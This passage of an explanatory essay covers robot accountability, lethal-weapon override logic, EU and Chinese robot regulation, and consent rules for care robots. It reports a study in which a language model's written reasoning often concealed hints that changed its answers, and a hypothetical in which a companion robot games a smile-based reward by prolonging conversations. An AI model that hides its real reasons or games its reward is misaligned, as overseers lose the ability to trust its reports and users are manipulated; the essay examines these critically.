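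These trials show that a log can help people reconstruct an accident, but not how much it helps, because every team had one. Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same accident and only half of them the log.

Winfield and colleagues also propose why-because analysis, a method for working out causes from facts. Investigators list what happened and what should have happened but didn't, then ask of each suspected cause whether the result would have occurred without it. By this test, Rose's missing bracelet was not a cause of the missing alarm, although the complex's manager might have been quick to blame it. The bracelet used the same faulty hub, so no alarm would have gone out even if she had worn it.

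### Signing for a robot in advance

Arkin's laboratory tried to settle who was responsible before a mission began. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe the responsibility advisor, a program that works alongside the ethical governor. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training.
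2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has approved.
3. It explains each obligation to use force, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor also manages the overrides that let two people approve a strike the governor has blocked. It logs each override and reports it to international authorities and US military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out such overrides entirely. At any time, a single operator can stop the robot from firing.

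The logic they chose for this has a dangerous flaw. Let G be true if the governor permits firing, and let O be true if the operator has overridden it. The final permission is

F = G ⊕ O

where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator blocks it. G and O are both true, so F is false and the robot can't fire. Then the target moves next to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. Now G is false, O is still true, and F becomes true. The operator's emergency stop has turned into permission to fire, without a second person's approval. The software could avoid this by cancelling the override whenever G changes, but a separate stop that always wins would be safer.

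To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. But people click through screens without reading them, and Arkin and colleagues did not yet know whether the advisor made users follow the laws of war more closely.

Even a careful reader may not be able to foresee what the robot will do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility can be clear if people explicitly accept it at every stage, including those who write the rules and those who translate them into code. Their ban on the robot learning during a mission also helps, and the advisor explains any changes to the rules beforehand.

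This is a good answer where the rules decide the outcome, because an operator who has read and accepted a rule can fairly be held responsible for using it. But the operator has no such knowledge of how the robot perceives its surroundings. If the robot misidentifies a farmer's spade as a rifle, it can kill the farmer while following every rule on the screen. Winfield and colleagues cite research that uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the operator's position, who takes the blame for errors that were not entirely under their control.

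People can sign an agreement to pay for harm they can't foresee, as insurers do, but signing doesn't make the harm their fault. If Rose's manager had signed a statement that the robot would detect falls, it could be fair to make the complex pay Rose's hospital bill, but not to blame the manager for sensor damage that nobody had warned about.

### Is there a gap in responsibility?

The draft standard for the black box requires each box to name one responsible person, with contact details. That tells Rose's neighbour whom to call, but it doesn't divide responsibility among the four parties:

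| Party | What they controlled | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot's sensors and its ways of calling for help | Wi-Fi fails, and care homes disinfect equipment |
| Integrator | How the robot and bracelet connected to the hub | One fault could disable both |
| Retirement complex | Cleaning and maintenance | Little about the disinfectant, unless the maker gave a warning |
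| Rule author | What the robot did when it lost its connection | An elderly user might not be able to fix it |

The log would show the robot's requests for help, but not who wrote the rule that triggered them or whether the manual mentioned disinfectant. Investigators would need design records to find that out, which is a good reason for IEEE 7001 to have separate levels for lawyers.

Many people share responsibility here, but all of it can be assigned. Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn are different. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator can do so, and Matthias concludes that holding them responsible would be unjust.

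In a variant of Rose's accident, the hub works, but the fall detector has kept learning in her flat. Rose stretches on the floor every morning, so the detector has learned to treat her being on the floor as normal. This looks like Matthias's responsibility gap, because nobody wrote that rule or knew it existed.

However, the maker only had to foresee that a detector that keeps learning might learn to ignore a fall, not predict this particular mistake. It could have added a fixed rule to call someone if Rose stayed down for half an hour, and selling a learning detector without such a rule was its own decision. The gap is therefore smaller than Matthias suggests, but it is real. If the maker had tested the detector thoroughly and added sensible safeguards, and Rose had still come to harm, there might be nobody to blame. Someone might still owe her compensation, and the question would be who,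 as with the rare side effects of a well-tested medicine.

### Rules without a moral agent to blame

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that nobody has given a good reason to make a robot itself a moral agent, which could be one way to fill the gap. They examine the usual reasons, including preventing harm, winning public trust, preventing immoral use and reasoning better than people do. On harm, they reply that we want robots to be safe, and a safe robot doesn't need to be a moral agent. They think companies should not develop such machines for sale until someone makes a better case.

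Rose's accident supports them. The investigators recommended a backup mobile connection, alerts to an engineer instead of to Rose, an emergency line for the hub, better microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet and no more disinfectant. These are all ordinary engineering and maintenance measures, and even excellent moral judgement would not have enabled the robot to call for help without a connection.

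But suppose the robot reaches Rose in time, and she tells it not to call anyone because she is afraid of being moved to a nursing home. Better sensors can't settle how much her refusal should count against the risk that she has broken her hip. Someone has to decide that and write it down, perhaps as a SLEEC rule with an exception for a head injury. Defenders of machine ethics can fairly say that the robot needs an explicit ethical rule in this case.

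That doesn't mean the robot can be blamed, any more than the rescue robot that Winfield called an "ethical zombie" on Robohub can. If the rule about Rose's refusal turns out to be bad, its author and whoever approved it should answer for it, and an engineer should correct the robot. The critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins is therefore a strong argument against calling a robot a moral agent, especially if a company might use the label to avoid responsibility, but a much weaker one against putting ethical rules in its software. Formosa and Ryan, who wrote partly in reply to the critique, would judge each kind of machine by its purpose, an approach that suits the case of Rose's refusal.

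Winfield, who built such robots, said in a 2025 talk that ethics for the people who make and use robots is far more pressing than ethics for the robots.

### When the robot writes its own explanation

A log of explicit rules can show the real reason for an action. Bremner and colleagues' layer stored each comparison it made, so its explanation came from the same data as its choice. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) covers how much of this to tell the user. People with a robot helping in the kitchen mostly wanted explanations when it surprised them, and they preferred short ones that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances.

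Robots driven by learned models can produce fluent explanations too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works. The black box could record this text in its field for reasons, but the text may not give the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When the hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, it mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The study tested language models, not robots, but investigators would be wise to check a robot's written reasoning against other evidence.

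Some of that evidence can come from the checking layer. RoboGuard, the 2025 design that turns general rules into constraints for a particular building, produces a map, a list of constraints and a plan. If a black box stored all three, investigators could run the plan through the check again and get the same result. They could also tell whether the language model had left out a constraint or a person was missing from the map. Qin and colleagues' 2026 layer puts each skill request through an admission check and a policy check, and a log could record both decisions. A model that turns pictures directly into movements makes no such requests, so there is much less to record.

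For a robot like that, the best evidence may come from rerunning the decision. Suppose Rose's robot had a learned planner that logged "resident is exercising" when the camera showed her on the floor. If the box had kept the picture and the exact version of the model, investigators could run the model on the same picture with the exercise mat edited out. If the output changed to a call for help, the mat would be a likely cause, which the maker could test in other homes. If the box had kept only the logged sentence, investigators would know what the robot got wrong but not why.

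## When standards become legal requirements

Rose's investigators could rerun the robot's decision only if its maker had chosen to store the picture and the model. IEEE 7001 describes what a robot's log should contain, but it is voluntary, so a maker can leave the log out to save money. A standard can become binding, or close to it, by any of these routes:

- *Citation in law.* A law names a standard and requires people to follow it. If a government required every care robot to reach level 4 for accident investigators, that part of IEEE 7001 would become compulsory there.
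- *Harmonisation.* An EU law sets general requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the resulting harmonised standard, authorities presume that a maker who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. A maker can use another method, but must then show that it meets them.
- *A mandatory national standard.* A government issues the standard itself as binding. In China, companies may not make, import or sell products that fail to meet such a standard.

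### What EU law requires of machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It doesn't cover weapons, so it would not apply to Arkin's armed robots. It also excludes many household appliances, and that exclusion could extend to a tea-carrying robot for the family home, though the regulation more clearly covers a similar robot for care homes.

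The table below lists several of its requirements that affect control software. Those on learning and software versions apply to all machines. The others apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy.

| Subject | Requirement | Example in a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on behaviour | The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | A tea robot may not teach itself to lift residents |
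| Learning | The maker must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the machine or an operator makes them | The robot may learn a shorter route, but not to pass dangerously close to people |
| Correction | People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | An engineer can undo a bad habit that the robot has learned |
| Decision log | The machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year | The log helps to show why the robot didn't stop for a resident |
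| Software versions | A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload | The log shows which version was running on a given day |
| Explanation | Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is going to do and why | The robot tells a nurse that it is waiting because someone is in the doorway |

Autonomous machines that move around must also meet a supervision requirement. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, describes a supervisor who receives alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must stay within a defined working area. In a care home, the supervisor might be a nurse who is busy washing someone when the alert arrives, so the robot would still need to stop by itself.

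A checking layer is well suited to enforcing the limit on tasks and movement. A maker could define the robot's task with a registered list of skills, like the one in Qin and colleagues' layer. If a model turns pictures directly into movements, a safety filter could keep the robot inside its movement space, but the maker would find it much harder to show that the robot always stays within its task.

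The legal requirements on changes also affect SLEEC@run.time, which lets people upload new rules while the robot is working. If those rules were critical to safety, the maker would have to protect them against tampering and have the robot collect evidence of any change. These requirements give legal force to part of what Vanderelst and Winfield wanted after they reversed their robot's ethics with a small edit.

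The decision log is of limited use to victims. Under the Machinery Regulation, it serves only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so Rose's family could not use this provision to demand the data. The provision also covers only decisions by safety systems, so the maker would not have to record why the robot entered a bathroom while someone was undressed.

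According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function. But makers complained that the meaning of "self-evolving" was unsettled, IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports. A fall detector that keeps learning in Rose's flat clearly qualifies, but one that the maker trains once and then freezes is harder to classify. The frozen detector can miss a fallen person just as easily, so there is a good case for an outside check on both.

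### How the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components in products that a third party must assess. Originally, the maker of a robot with such a component would have had to comply with both laws in full. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026.

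Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its present rules on self-evolving behaviour |
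| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for listed uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products, and, at the latest, the new AI requirements for machinery |

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The EU postponed them, partly because the standards that makers needed were late, but it did not postpone the Machinery Regulation.

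KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change for machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that lawmakers wanted to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them. It adds that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

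From January 2027, a maker must keep a learning robot within its limits, possibly without a harmonised standard that explains how to show this. The July amendment's temporary solution for high-risk AI is to follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but delays to those standards helped to cause the postponement. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability.

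### Ethical hazards outside machinery law

The Machinery Regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". BS 8611's idea of an ethical hazard is much wider. If a woman with dementia believes a robot loves her, or if her family visits less because she has it, machinery law mostly does not apply unless her health suffers.

It does cover some psychological harm. Makers must reduce the stress that operators face, and must consider the stress of interacting with the machine when they design protection against moving parts. This could apply to an arm that swings past someone's face. But an "operator" is someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A nurse fits that definition, but a resident who only receives tea from the robot probably doesn't. The robot might therefore have to explain its plans to the nurse but not to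 the resident.

Under this definition, a checking layer that keeps the robot away from a child serves a safety function because it reduces a risk of injury, but one that keeps the camera off in the bathroom does not. The maker of the second layer would face none of the special requirements for safety functions, even though both layers might run on the same software.

Other EU laws cover some of the remaining harms. Data protection law still applies to what the robot records, and the AI Act requires makers to let people know they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious. A robot that infers feelings from a face or voice may count as an emotion recognition system. It is uncertain whether the Commission's new requirements for machinery will protect privacy or prevent discrimination. They must take account of the AI Act's objectives, which include protecting fundamental rights, but the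 amendment describes them as "health and safety requirements".

### Robots that balance and robots that serve

Two international standards in progress will matter for robots that work among people. One is a replacement for the first edition of ISO 13482, which was published in 2014 and covered personal care robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the new edition, which covers service robots in personal and professional use, but not industrial or medical robots. It was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. A project page from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, links the European version to the Machinery Regulation. Following the European version would create a presumption of conformity with the regulation only after the Official Journal cites that version.

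The other standard, ISO 25785-1, concerns robots that must keep adjusting to stay upright, such as humanoids and four-legged robots. Existing standards left a gap because, as BSI explains, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of an industrial robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial use. Companies were already using such robots when BSI described the gap.

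Balancing robots need their own standard partly because the usual response to danger, cutting the power, can make them fall over. If a uniform pole 1.6 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 6.9 m/s (√(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pole's height). A humanoid would probably collapse more slowly, but its head could still hit a child much faster than a factory arm is allowed to move near a worker. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by permitting a stop that keeps the motors powered where the work requires it, and by requiring that an emergency stop not create additional risks.

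ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* shows that ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, with several stages left. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. *Robotics*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard too. Someone buying a humanoid for a care home would have to consult ISO 13482 instead.

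### China's guidelines and planned standards

China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists their principles as human well-being, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. Under the guidelines, robots should carry a clear sign that they are robots, and people should be able to pause them, adjust them or shut them down.

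*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, describes stricter requirements for companion robots. Developers should assess whether users may become attached to the robot, depend on it or find it hard to leave, and should provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. For robots that keep learning, developers should define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm a decision.

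Gong Ke, a member of the committee that drew up the guidelines, explains this caution in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026). Engineers can often reverse a software error, but a robot's mistake may be a physical act that nobody can undo. Developers should therefore repeat the risk assessment after a major update, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting. If a company moved a fall detector from hospitals to private flats, where people exercise on the floor, a new assessment might reveal the problem that Rose's robot had.

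The guidelines apply to research and development and don't set a test that a finished robot must pass. On 2 December, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. The other eight would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*).

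None of these standards is in force. The ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December on its plans to write them, so the requirements could still change. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, describe the planned content of the ethical standard. A checking layer could test some of it directly, but other parts need human judgement:

| Planned requirement | What a checking layer could test | What people would have to judge |
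|---|---|---|
| The robot discloses that it is a robot whenever it is on | Whether a light or message is active | Whether the user notices and understands it |
| The user confirms before intimate contact | Whether there is a matching confirmation | Which contact is intimate, and whether the person can consent |
| One touch turns off emotional mode | Whether the mode is off before the robot uses an emotional phrase or gesture | Which phrases and gestures belong to the mode |
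| The robot protects privacy in private settings | Whether the camera is off in a bathroom | Which other situations are private |
| Each robot has a unique, tamper-proof identifier | Whether the code is present and valid when the robot starts | Who is responsible for an incident |
| The robot does not encourage emotional dependence | Whether a sentence contains a banned phrase, such as "don't leave me" | Whether the person has become dependent, and whether the robot contributed |

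The last requirement is the hardest to turn into code. A robot could make someone dependent through hundreds of kind remarks, each of which would pass a check. The guidelines' ban on optimising for attachment applies earlier, during training. Suppose a developer rewards a robot with

reward = comfort + λ × minutes of use

An auditor can read the program and require λ to be zero. But if the robot estimates comfort by counting smiles, it may still learn to prolong conversations, because a longer visit produces more smiles. The auditor would need to watch how people's use changes over several months.

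### Confirmation as a control rule

The confirmation requirement is much easier to program. Suppose a humanoid helps a woman to wash, and let k be the contact that its main controller proposes, such as washing her back. For any contact on a list of intimate ones, the checking layer permits k only if

confirmed(k) ∧ (t − t_c ≤ 120 seconds) ∧ ¬stopped

where t is the present time, t_c is when she confirmed, and "stopped" becomes true if she tells the robot to stop. The two-minute limit is invented, as is this example:

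| Time | What happens | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00:00 | The controller proposes washing her back | Blocks the contact and has the robot ask her |
| 8:00:10 | She says yes | Allows the robot to wash her back |
| 8:01:00 | The controller proposes washing her chest | Blocks it and has the robot ask again |
| 8:01:10 | She says "stop" | Withdraws the arm and blocks any further intimate contact |

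A model checker could prove that the layer never allows intimate contact without a recent confirmation. The designers would still have to decide who may reset "stopped", and when, so that the robot doesn't keep pestering her.

The rule would also be dangerous in an emergency. If she slips, the robot may have to grab her around the chest, and there is no time to ask. The designers could add a separate rule, with its own conditions, that permits contact to prevent a fall. Dementia is a harder problem, because the layer can register that she said yes but can't determine whether she understood the question. A nurse or relative may have to decide beforehand whether the robot should wash her at all.

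### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The clearest advantage of binding rules is that authorities can enforce them. Under the Machinery Regulation, regulators can have a dangerous machine withdrawn from sale or recalled, whereas no authority checks whether a maker has used BS 8611.

Makers object mainly to the cost and the timing. IBF Solutions reports that four European industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the rules on self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after it had finished explaining them. They also asked it to delay the cybersecurity rules until 11 December 2027, when a separate EU cybersecurity law takes full effect. A revised request, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), covered only cybersecurity. The industry estimated that compliance would cost over a million euros for each platform architecture, with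 extra costs of five million for some makers.

The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. It argued that outside assessment is crucial when AI performs a safety function, and that companies that had done nothing since the rules were announced would not use extra time either. The second argument is too sweeping, because a company can want to comply and still not know what "self-evolving" means. The makers' argument supports publishing guidance quickly more strongly than it supports letting a robot with an unassessed safety system work near people.

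Voluntary standards aren't necessarily quicker to write. According to DIN, the revision of ISO 13482 began in November 2021 and was still awaiting approval more than four and a half years later. Sárosi found that the main safety standards similarly lag behind humanoid technology. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) reports an 18-month cycle for each of the planned Chinese standards, but AiSeek is a news aggregator, so this figure needs confirmation. Stan reports that the Chinese makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethical standard. They know what their robots can do, but they also benefit from requirements that are cheap to meet. A seven-day comment period gives patients' families and care workers little chance to balance the makers' influence.

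Voluntary methods fit particular settings better than binding rules do. A team using BS 8611 could decide that a small light is enough to show visitors that a robot is a robot, and that spoken reminders would upset a resident with dementia. A binding rule on continuous disclosure might not allow the team to make that choice. The emotional off switch could also cause distress if a member of staff pressed it while the resident was talking to the robot. The care home would still need an ethical risk assessment to decide who may use the switch and how to prepare the resident for the change.

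Binding rules must also specify which products they cover, and makers can design products that fall outside that scope. The planned Chinese standard covers humanoids, so a company could avoid its off-switch requirement by putting the same affectionate software into a robot cat.
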